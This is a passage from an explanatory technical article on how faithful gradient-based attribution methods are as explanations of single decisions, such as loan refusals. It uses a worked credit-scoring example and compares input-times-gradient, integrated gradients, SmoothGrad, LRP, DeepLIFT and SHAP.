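# Faithfulness of gradient-based attributions as explanations for individual decisions

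## What does an attribution say about one decision?

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph or a borrower's income, a number that represents its part in the output. Gradient-based attributions calculate these numbers from the model's derivatives, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes. Engineers use them to find out why a network labelled a photograph as a dog, doctors to see what lay behind a risk score, and lenders to work out why a model turned an applicant down. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model computed. Researchers disagree about how faithful gradient-based attributions are for a single decision. This matters in lending because US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

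### A small credit model

A model here is a function that takes feature values and returns a score. A decision also requires a threshold, such as the score at which a lender approves an application rather than refusing it. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) insist on distinguishing the score from the decision. A lender may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough, so the same risk estimate can lead to approval or refusal.

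The worked examples use one invented model with four features and a pass mark of 0:

score = 5 + 0.02 × income − 0.15 × amount requested − 3 × card utilisation − 0.5 × recent credit inquiries

Income and amount are in thousands of dollars. Card utilisation is the share of available card credit a person is using, from 0 to 1. Inquiries are lenders' recent checks of the person's credit file.

| | Weight in the model | The applicant | The average applicant |
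|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | +0.02 | 60 | 60 |
| Amount requested ($ thousands) | −0.15 | 20 | 20 |
| Card utilisation (0 to 1) | −3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Score | | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| Decision | | refusal | approval |

The two have the same income and want the same loan. They differ only in utilisation and inquiries, and 3.3 points separate their scores.

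The slope of the score with respect to a feature is the change in the score per unit of change in that feature, with the other features held fixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines it more exactly as the limit of that ratio as the change in the feature shrinks towards zero. The list of slopes, one per feature, is the gradient. In the credit model the slopes are the weights. Another thousand dollars of income adds 0.02 to the score, and another inquiry subtracts 0.5. Slopes are hard to compare because each depends on the units of its feature. The slope for utilisation is much larger in magnitude than the one for income, but utilisation can never change by more than 1, while two applicants' incomes can differ by 100 units, or $100,000.

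In a neural network, the slopes usually change from one input to the next, so each gradient is specific to an input. The credit model is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere. This makes it an easy case for any explanation method, and if a method gives a misleading explanation here, the model's complexity is not the cause.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) define a feature attribution method as any rule that takes a model and an input and returns one number per feature. A rule that gave every feature the number 1 would qualify. The definition doesn't specify what makes an attribution correct, and they observe that the field has reached no consensus on this. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods whose scores are supposed to add up to a specified total. They argue that each of these methods compares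 the input with a reference point, whether or not its users notice. The reference may be a row of zeros, the average of the population or a sample of real cases. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

They also warn against reading an attribution as a statement about causes in the world. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, anyone with access to a computer model can easily find out what drives its output by altering an input and running the model again. The result does not show whether people who pay down their cards become better at repaying loans.

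### One decision and the whole model

An analyst could accurately say that the credit model generally counts high utilisation against people and income slightly in their favour, but this would not explain why this applicant failed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) calls such descriptions an "ensemble view" and proposes using gradients to explain cases one at a time.

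One of their demonstrations used a classic set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. They trained a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, fitted a smooth approximation to it, and computed the approximation's slope at each flower. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but *Iris setosa* flowers were classified as not versicolor because their petals were too small, and *Iris virginica* flowers because theirs were too large. An overall ranking of features would put petal size at the top without showing this difference.

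The flower classifier's gradients vary from flower to flower, which is why they could be used to tell the cases apart. In the credit model, the gradient is the same for the refused applicant as for everyone else, so on its own it describes only the model. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a similar result from a regression example with known effects. For the features with linear effects, plain gradients were close to one in case after case, and the paper concludes that they are unsuitable for showing what a feature did in an individual prediction. To say something about one applicant, a method for a linear model has to use that applicant's own values.

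### From photographs to people

Gradients became a popular form of explanation through image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and computed the slope of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. The slope is steepest for the pixels where a small change affects the score most. The sizes of the slopes, displayed as a picture, form a saliency map, and Simonyan and colleagues expected its bright areas to fall on the object. They tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. The slopes did carry information about location, although the error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning system, which, unlike theirs, had learned from examples that showed where the objects were.

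Several things then encouraged the use of the technique for decisions about people. It was easy to compute. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) notes that a standard software library computes the gradient in one line of code. There was also demand for explanations, which *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) traces to interviews with the people affected, design guidelines and legal frameworks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists medical uses of related attribution methods in intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and clinical trials. In one of the trial studies, researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

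Lenders had their own motive for using attributions. They had long used scorecards, which are about as simple as the model above, but according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), they have more recently adopted complex machine-learning models. They still had to state reasons, and an attribution, with one score per feature, already looks much like a list of reasons.

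The analogy with photographs is limited because a viewer can see whether the bright patch covers the dog, but nobody can locate the reason for a refusal by looking at a loan application.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A bright patch on the dog shows only that the map agrees with the viewer's idea of what the network ought to use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can have one without the other. If a network recognises dogs by the grass behind them, a map that highlights the grass is faithful but implausible.

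Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will act on reasons the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be involved in scoring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

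Checking whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

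*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) describes a credit-scoring model that has learned to give low scores to everyone from one ethnic group, most of whose members in the data have low incomes. A simpler model that uses only income may reproduce nearly all of its scores. An explanation drawn from the simpler model would name income, which sounds reasonable, and would conceal the discrimination. So an explanation can come from a model that closely matches the original's outputs and still misrepresent how the original produces them.

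Recent experiments also find that plausibility and faithfulness don't always improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that steer image models away from misleading shortcuts. Some of them made gradient-based explanations more plausible but improved their faithfulness less consistently. Another made the models more robust to a change in the shortcut but could make the explanations less faithful. Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that a decision is good. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, notes that a model can give a wrong answer along with an accurate account of how it reached it.

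Boggust and colleagues doubt that faithfulness is a productive goal. They argue that a saliency method has to leave things out, since a complete account of a network would be an unreadable printout of its weights. This is a good objection to demanding completeness but a weaker one to demanding accuracy, because a short statement can omit most of the truth and still be correct in what it asserts. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that some loss is unavoidable and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

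### What "the model relied on this feature" can mean

We can't check whether an attribution is accurate without knowing what it means, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the attribution alone does not settle this. The same list of numbers could be a prediction of how the score will respond to changes, a ranking of the features, or a way of picking out the top few. The everyday phrase "the model relied on this feature" also has at least three meanings.

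An attribution can mean that the output is sensitive to the feature, so that a small change in the feature would change the score. The gradient measures this sensitivity directly, without a reference point or a decision threshold.

An attribution can mean that a feature moved the score away from what it would have been for some reference input. This contribution depends on both the reference and the person's actual value, since a feature that matches the reference contributes nothing.

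It can also mean that the feature was decisive, so that a different value would have reversed the decision. Whether this is true depends on the pass mark and on how large a change in the feature we consider.

The amount requested in the credit example shows how far these can diverge. The score is sensitive to it, since each extra $1,000 lowers the score by 0.15 points. Compared with the average applicant, it made no contribution, because both asked for $20,000. Compared with someone who asked for nothing, it lowered the score. It was also decisive, because a request for $10,000 would have raised the score to exactly 0, and the lender would have approved it. Even in a linear model with four features, then, there is no single answer to whether the model "relied on" the size of the loan.

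A feature can also contribute a lot to the score without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, a pass mark of 1, and the score A + B + 10AC + 10BC. When all three features are present, the score is 22. They measure contributions with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, and get 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. But C can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only when A or B is present, and either of those is enough to pass without it. Reversing the decision requires removing both A and B.

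These distinctions are easy to miss because papers use the same terms differently. Bastings and Filippova reserve "sensitivity" for what the gradient measures and "saliency" for the effect of an input on the prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the plain gradient "saliency". *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses "saliency" for the whole family of methods and keeps "attribution" for those that divide the output into parts that add up to it.

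Much of the published disagreement about gradients, and most of the results on whether attributions work, depend on whether a researcher takes an attribution to mean a feature's contribution to the prediction or the effect of changing that feature. The inventors of integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes between a reference input and the real one, call plain gradients a poor attribution scheme in The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*. They want scores that account for the entire prediction, and slopes at a single point can leave nearly all of it unexplained. Potyka and colleagues require scores to be proportional to the change in output when a feature changes, and conclude that the gradient is the method of choice for smooth models with continuous data. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods whose scores add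 up to the full difference from a reference, including integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. All three findings can hold for the same network, because the Google post is about contribution and the other two are about the effect of changing a feature.

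## How do gradient-based methods compute their scores?

Gradient-based methods start from the slope of the output with respect to each feature, whether a method is meant to measure the feature's contribution or the effect of changing it. In a neural network, backpropagation computes these slopes. A network is a long chain of simple operations. By the chain rule, the slope along any route from a feature to the output is the product of the slopes of its steps, and the feature's slope is the sum over all routes. Software runs the input forward through the network to get the output, then works back from the output to the features, multiplying as it goes. A single backward pass gives the slope for every feature, however many there are. The methods differ in where they take the slopes, how often they take them and what they multiply them by.

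### The plain gradient

Let f be the model, x the input and xᵢ the value of feature i. The plain gradient gives feature i the score

∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency maps by comparison with a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one input a linear formula approximates it. For an input z near x,

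f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The first-order Taylor expansion of f approximates it near a given input as a linear function, whose weights are the slopes of f at that input. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute slope among its three colour channels.

Saliency maps use the absolute value of the gradient, which hides whether a feature counts for or against the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) left them out of its comparison of methods for that reason. The plain gradient with its sign kept takes the least computation of all attributions, at one forward and one backward pass.

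### Input-times-gradient

Input-times-gradient multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The product estimates how much of the output would disappear if the feature were zero. To see this, take the Taylor formula and let z be the same as x except that feature i is 0. Every term in the sum vanishes apart from the one for feature i, which leaves

f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ f(x) − xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

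and therefore

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described the method in these terms and found that it gave much better saliency maps than the gradient alone. The estimate extends the slope at x all the way down to zero, so its accuracy depends on how straight the function is over that distance. In a linear model the slope never changes and the estimate is exact. For the refused applicant:

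| | Slope | Applicant's value | Input-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | +0.02 | 60 | +1.2 |
| Amount requested ($ thousands) | −0.15 | 20 | −3.0 |
| Card utilisation (0 to 1) | −3 | 0.9 | −2.7 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −0.5 | 4 | −2.0 |

The four scores add up to −6.5. Adding the model's constant of 5, which belongs to no feature, gives the applicant's score of −1.5. All four scores are now in the same unit, points of credit score. If the lender recorded income in dollars instead of thousands, the slope would be a thousand times smaller and the value a thousand times larger, so income would still get +1.2.

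Ancona and colleagues use a small example to show how much the plain gradient can differ from the product of gradient and input. An investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the money in one investment plus 10 times the money in another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if the investor has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the capital will come from the first.

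The scores also add up to the whole output in some neural networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This common unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so for a particular input, each ReLU is either on or off. The units that are off contribute nothing, and the rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds. If no unit adds a constant of its own (a bias), the network behaves around that input like a linear model with no constant, so the products of each feature and its slope add up exactly to the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this and extends it to networks with biases, where the features' scores leave a remainder: the sum of each bias times the slope of the output with respect to that bias. The 5 in the credit model is a remainder of this kind.

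### When two features act together

The credit model only adds up the contributions of its inputs. A more complicated model might also multiply inputs together, for instance to count high utilisation more heavily against people with many inquiries. The simplest such function is f = x₁ × x₂, which outputs 6 at the input (3, 2).

Consider a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, to give an output of 6. The slope for x₁ is 2, because raising x₁ by one adds 2 to the product, and the slope for x₂ is 3. Input-times-gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 to x₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 to x₂. The scores add up to 12, twice the output.

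Each score still correctly estimates how much the output falls when its feature alone is set to zero. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero takes the output from 6 to 0. The two scores add up to 12, but setting both features to zero lowers the output by only 6, because the sum counts the same 6 points twice.

No pair of scores can match both the effect of removing each feature alone, which requires scores of 6 and 6, and the effect of removing both, which requires scores that add up to 6. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for the methods they compare. The scores can match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. For other models, whoever designs a method that gives one score per feature has to choose which effects the scores will match.

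### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gives up the effect of removing one feature and makes the total come out right. The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, taking slopes all the way along. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

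The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes from baseline to input.

For the product with a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (3α, 2α). The slope for x₁ equals x₂, which rises from 0 to 2 along the line and averages 1. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives x₁ a score of 3. The slope for x₂ equals x₁, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x₂ a score of 3 too. The scores add up to 6, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

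This property, completeness, holds for almost any differentiable model. Over a very short step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. Adding up each feature's contributions over all the steps gives its score, so the scores add up to the total change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness especially desirable when people use the size of a model's output and not just its top label, as in their example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features.

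A computer replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With 20 points, the two scores for the product are 3.15 each, which is 5% too high. With 300 points, they are 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of its correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Because of completeness, the user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output, and add points if they disagree. In *Deep Model Explainability*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit scoring, a small network trained on Taiwanese card-default data passes this check with an error of 0.24% at 128 points. The check detects only numerical error, so scores computed from a badly chosen baseline can pass it too.

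### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at integrated gradients by setting out axioms that an attribution method should satisfy. They had found that experiments could not tell a badly behaved method from a badly behaved model, and they hoped that axioms would at least rule out errors due to the method. Input-times-gradient, with zero as its reference point, already satisfies four of the six:

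| Axiom | Requirement | Does input-times-gradient satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | No: the slope can be zero at the input even though the feature raised the output on the way there |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores | Yes |
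| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | Yes |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | No: see the product above |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal scores | Yes |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity matters for models that combine the votes of several others. It also discusses an axiom that scores should not change if someone stretches or shifts a feature's scale and adjusts the model and the baseline to match. Input-times-gradient satisfies this axiom for stretching, as the example of income in dollars shows, but not for shifting, because its reference point stays at zero.

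Completeness alone does not determine how the total is divided between the features. Suppose x₁ moves from 0 to 3 before x₂ moves, instead of both moving together along the straight line. Changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets all 6. The total is correct, but two features that play identical parts in the formula get very different scores. Moving x₂ first reverses the scores.

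Sundararajan and colleagues use symmetry to exclude such routes. They borrow a theorem from economics, which uses the same mathematics to divide the cost of a shared project among its users. According to the theorem, only methods based on routes from the baseline to the input satisfy all four of implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only single route that always respects symmetry. Sarpong and Commey note that several different sets of axioms lead to this method, which strengthens the case for it, but that each proof considers only a class of methods fixed in advance. The axioms also don't determine which baseline is right.

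### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad also averages slopes, but it takes them around the input instead of along a line from a baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients of the n noisy copies:

(1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + noiseₖ

Saliency maps of photographs look speckled. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" suggests that this may be because the gradient of a ReLU network changes sharply over tiny distances. The paper shows such changes for one pixel by moving gradually from a photograph to a copy that viewers can't tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for that pixel changed a great deal. Averaging the gradient over the neighbourhood should therefore be more informative than taking it at one exact point.

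Smilkov and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies, so the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. They judged the maps by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object, which is evidence of plausibility. They acknowledge that the sharper maps might have some other cause.

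SmoothGrad's scores are still slopes, and they do not sum to any particular quantity. In the credit model, they equal the weights. For the product at (3, 2), the noise cancels over many copies and the scores approach the ordinary slopes, 2 and 3. The same averaging works with other methods, and Smilkov and colleagues also applied it to integrated gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

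Integrated gradients requires dozens of backward passes. Two other methods require only one because they change the rule for passing scores backwards through the network.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output as the amount to share out. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If unit i has the value xᵢ and feeds unit j with weight wⱼᵢ, and unit j has the bias bⱼ, then i receives this fraction of j's amount:

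wⱼᵢxᵢ / (Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ ± ε)

The epsilon version of LRP uses a small number, ε, to keep the denominator away from zero. The credit model is effectively a single unit with an output of −1.5. Income contributes +1.2 to that output, so its fraction is 1.2 / −1.5 = −0.8. Multiplying this fraction by the output of −1.5 gives income a score of +1.2, the same as its input-times-gradient score.

DeepLIFT works with differences from a reference input, which plays the part of the baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run both inputs through the network and record how much each unit changes between them. In the basic version, the Rescale rule, they replace the slope of each non-linear unit with a ratio over the whole change:

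(output − reference output) / (input − reference input)

DeepLIFT computes its scores by multiplying these ratios and the weights backwards through the network, then multiplying the result by each feature's difference from the reference. One example in the DeepLIFT paper is a single ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If the input is 12, the output is 2. The slope there is 1, so input-times-gradient assigns 12 to the feature and −10 to the bias. With a reference input of 0, where the output is also 0, the DeepLIFT ratio is 2/12, so the feature gets 12 × 2/12 = 2, which is the actual change in output.

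Ancona and colleagues show how close these methods are to each other. They rewrite epsilon-LRP as the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at each non-linear unit. DeepLIFT becomes the distance from the reference times a gradient modified by its own ratio. From this they prove two equivalences, treating ε as small enough to ignore:

- Epsilon-LRP equals input-times-gradient if ReLUs are the only non-linear units. A ReLU's ratio of output to input is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, which is also its slope.
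- Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a reference of zero if the network has no biases and every non-linear unit turns zero into zero, as ReLU does. An all-zero input then produces zero at every unit, so the difference from the reference is just the value itself.

In a ReLU network without biases, therefore, epsilon-LRP, input-times-gradient and DeepLIFT give identical scores. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same scores too, because scaling an input up from zero doesn't change which units are on, so the gradient stays constant. In a linear model, all four methods agree even if there is a constant, provided the baseline is zero. But networks often do have biases, as Shrikumar and colleagues observed in 2016, and a bias can change the scores a lot. For the ReLU that subtracts 10, epsilon-LRP and input-times-gradient both give the feature 12, while DeepLIFT gives it 2.

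The shortcuts can fail outside these conditions. A sigmoid unit turns 0 into 0.5, so its ratio of output to input becomes very large for inputs near 0. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP gave no meaningful results with such units, and that DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies features together. Their implementation leaves the slopes of a multiplication unchanged, so the inputs of x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2) would again get scores of 6 and 6. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a special rule for products that gives 3 and 3.

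Both methods also violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two ReLU networks that compute the same function. One subtracts 1 from x₁ before a ReLU and the other subtracts it afterwards. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Two lenders whose models gave the same output for every possible applicant could therefore get different DeepLIFT scores for the same person because their engineers arranged the arithmetic differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and Shapley-based scores among the methods without this problem.

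### Shapley values and expected gradients

A Shapley value also measures a feature's contribution relative to a reference, but it uses outputs instead of slopes. For a model with n features, the value for feature i is

Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is any group of features that excludes i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is how much the output changes when i is added to S.

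For the product at (3, 2) with a reference of zero, the two features can be added in either order. The first adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each feature's Shapley value is the average, 3. Integrated gradients gave the same result, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. On the straight line from zero, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole output of 1 and assigns x₂ nothing. Shapley values assign each feature ½, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

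Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also use a uniqueness theorem to argue for Shapley values. Besides a form of completeness, they require consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features, that feature's score must not fall. Only Shapley values meet their requirements. This doesn't contradict the theorem for integrated gradients, whose proof considers only methods that follow a single route, because Shapley values average over many routes, one for each order in which features can be added. Choosing between the two methods therefore takes more than mathematics.

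Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, fills in the missing features with their expected values from a set of background data. If the model is linear and the features are independent, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Otherwise the calculation is slow, because every extra feature doubles the number of groups, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features.

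Slopes provide an approximation. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define expected gradients as the average of integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data:

average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Calculating the integral separately for each baseline would take a lot of computation. Instead, the method repeatedly draws one baseline and one random point on the line between it and the input, computes the gradient at that point, and averages the results. According to its documentation, the SHAP software library uses 200 draws by default. The documentation also says that as the number of draws grows, the sum of the scores approaches the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the background data.

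GradientSHAP is closely related to expected gradients. According to the documentation of the software library Captum, it also adds noise to the input and assumes that the features are independent. Deep SHAP, proposed by Lundberg and Lee, uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to combine Shapley values for small parts of the network into scores for the whole network. All of these methods produce estimates. For a function such as the smaller of two numbers, the scores from expected gradients are still based on the scores that integrated gradients gives for each baseline.

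### Why tree ensembles need a different method

Gradient-based methods don't help with many of the models that lenders use. Credit data usually come as a table, and a popular model for tables is an ensemble of decision trees, which adds up the outputs of many trees. (The "gradient" in "gradient-boosted trees" refers to how the software builds them.) Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and ends with a fixed number. For example, a tree might test whether card utilisation is above 0.5 and subtract 2 points if it is.

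An applicant at 0.9 loses 2 points on that question. But moving from 0.9 to 0.89 or 0.91 doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero. The output of a tree ensemble is flat everywhere except at the thresholds, where it jumps and has no slope. The plain gradient and input-times-gradient therefore give every feature a score of zero. Integrated gradients does too, because the slopes it averages along the line are all zero and it leaves out the jumps. Completeness fails because the function isn't continuous.

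Shapley values are calculated from outputs alone, so the jumps are not a problem. An applicant at 0.9 gets 2 points less from the question than one at 0.3, and the calculation includes this difference. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents Tree SHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to find exact Shapley values quickly. For T trees with at most L end points each, a maximum depth of D and M features, the number of steps is proportional to T × L × D² instead of T × L × M × 2ᴹ. With 23 features and trees six questions deep, the factor after T × L falls from about 193 million to 36.

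### What people use now

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) names SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME as the most widely used attribution methods and says that people typically choose among them by convention, not measured accuracy. LIME doesn't use gradients. It runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results.

The methods also differ in speed. Katakam timed them on neural networks with 20 features and test sets of 1,000 cases. Input-times-gradient took about 0.01 seconds per dataset, integrated gradients with 50 points about 2 seconds, LIME about 15 seconds and Deep SHAP about 33 seconds. All four are fast enough for a lender to explain a single refusal, so speed matters more to someone who has to explain every case in a large portfolio repeatedly.

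*Deep Model Explainability* describes Tree SHAP as the standard choice for boosted trees in credit scoring. For neural networks that read tables, the chapter often recommends Deep SHAP as the default because it is faster than integrated gradients. For lenders' networks that read loan applicants' own descriptions of why they need the money, it lists gradient-based methods alongside LIME and methods that follow attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others.

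Gradient-based methods need an extra step for language models, which convert text into numbers before processing it. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient gives a score for every number in the list. Ancona and colleagues, working with film reviews, added these scores to get one score per word, and Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. These methods are still available for current models. For example, *Gradient Shap*, part of the Interpreto software toolkit, applies GradientSHAP to a language model and its tokenizer.

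## When does input-times-gradient measure the input instead of the model?

Input-times-gradient gives the refused applicant's loan request the largest score of the four features, −3.0. Yet this applicant asked for $20,000, exactly as much as the average applicant, whom the lender approves. The fault shows up when we calculate the scores for both people:

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Difference |
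|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Amount requested | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Card utilisation | −2.7 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | −6.5 | −3.2 | −3.3 |

Every request for $20,000 gets −3.0, whether the lender approves it or not, so this number can't explain why one of these two people was rejected. The last column shows contributions relative to the average applicant. Utilisation and inquiries account for the whole 3.3-point gap.

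Both calculations use exact slopes but multiply them by different distances. Input-times-gradient measures distance from zero, so a feature whose values all lie far from zero can get a large score for everyone, even if it hardly varies from person to person. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, calls this "input dominance" and warns that it also affects DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In a linear model, switching to either method does not help if the baseline stays at zero, because all three give the same scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove more generally that, on a smooth model, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and a sensitivity axiom gives scores equal to input-times-gradient plus a remainder. The remainder is small if the model is nearly linear. They suggest that the faults of input-times-gradient may carry over to these methods.

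### Units and zero points

A lender can record card utilisation in several ways without changing any decision, as long as it adjusts the model to match:

| How the lender records utilisation | Slope | Applicant's value | Input-times-gradient | Contribution measured from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit used | −3 | 0.9 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Percentage of credit used | −0.03 | 90 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
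| Share of credit unused | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 | −1.8 |

The plain gradient depends on the units. Utilisation has the steepest slope of the four features when the lender records it as a share, but only the third steepest as a percentage, behind inquiries and the amount requested. Multiplying by the input solves this problem because the product stays the same when the units change, as with income in dollars.

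Input-times-gradient also changes when an input's zero point moves. If the lender records unused credit instead of used credit, the model needs a weight of +3 instead of −3 and a constant of 2 instead of 5. Everyone's score stays the same, but input-times-gradient now counts the applicant's nearly exhausted cards slightly in their favour.

In general, adding m to a feature with weight w and subtracting w × m from the constant leaves every output unchanged. But the feature's input-times-gradient score changes from w × x to w × x + w × m. The extra term depends only on the model and the data format, not on the applicant. Even a modest shift can change the top reason. For example, if the lender's smallest loan is $5,000 and the lender records only the amount above that, the request's score becomes −2.25 and utilisation becomes the top reason.

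### Two networks with the same outputs

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* demonstrates the same fault in neural networks that read handwritten digits. The first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned from images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The researchers then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. They kept all the weights and changed only the biases in the first layer. If a unit computes w·x + b and the shift adds m to the input, a new bias of b − w·m cancels it:

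w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

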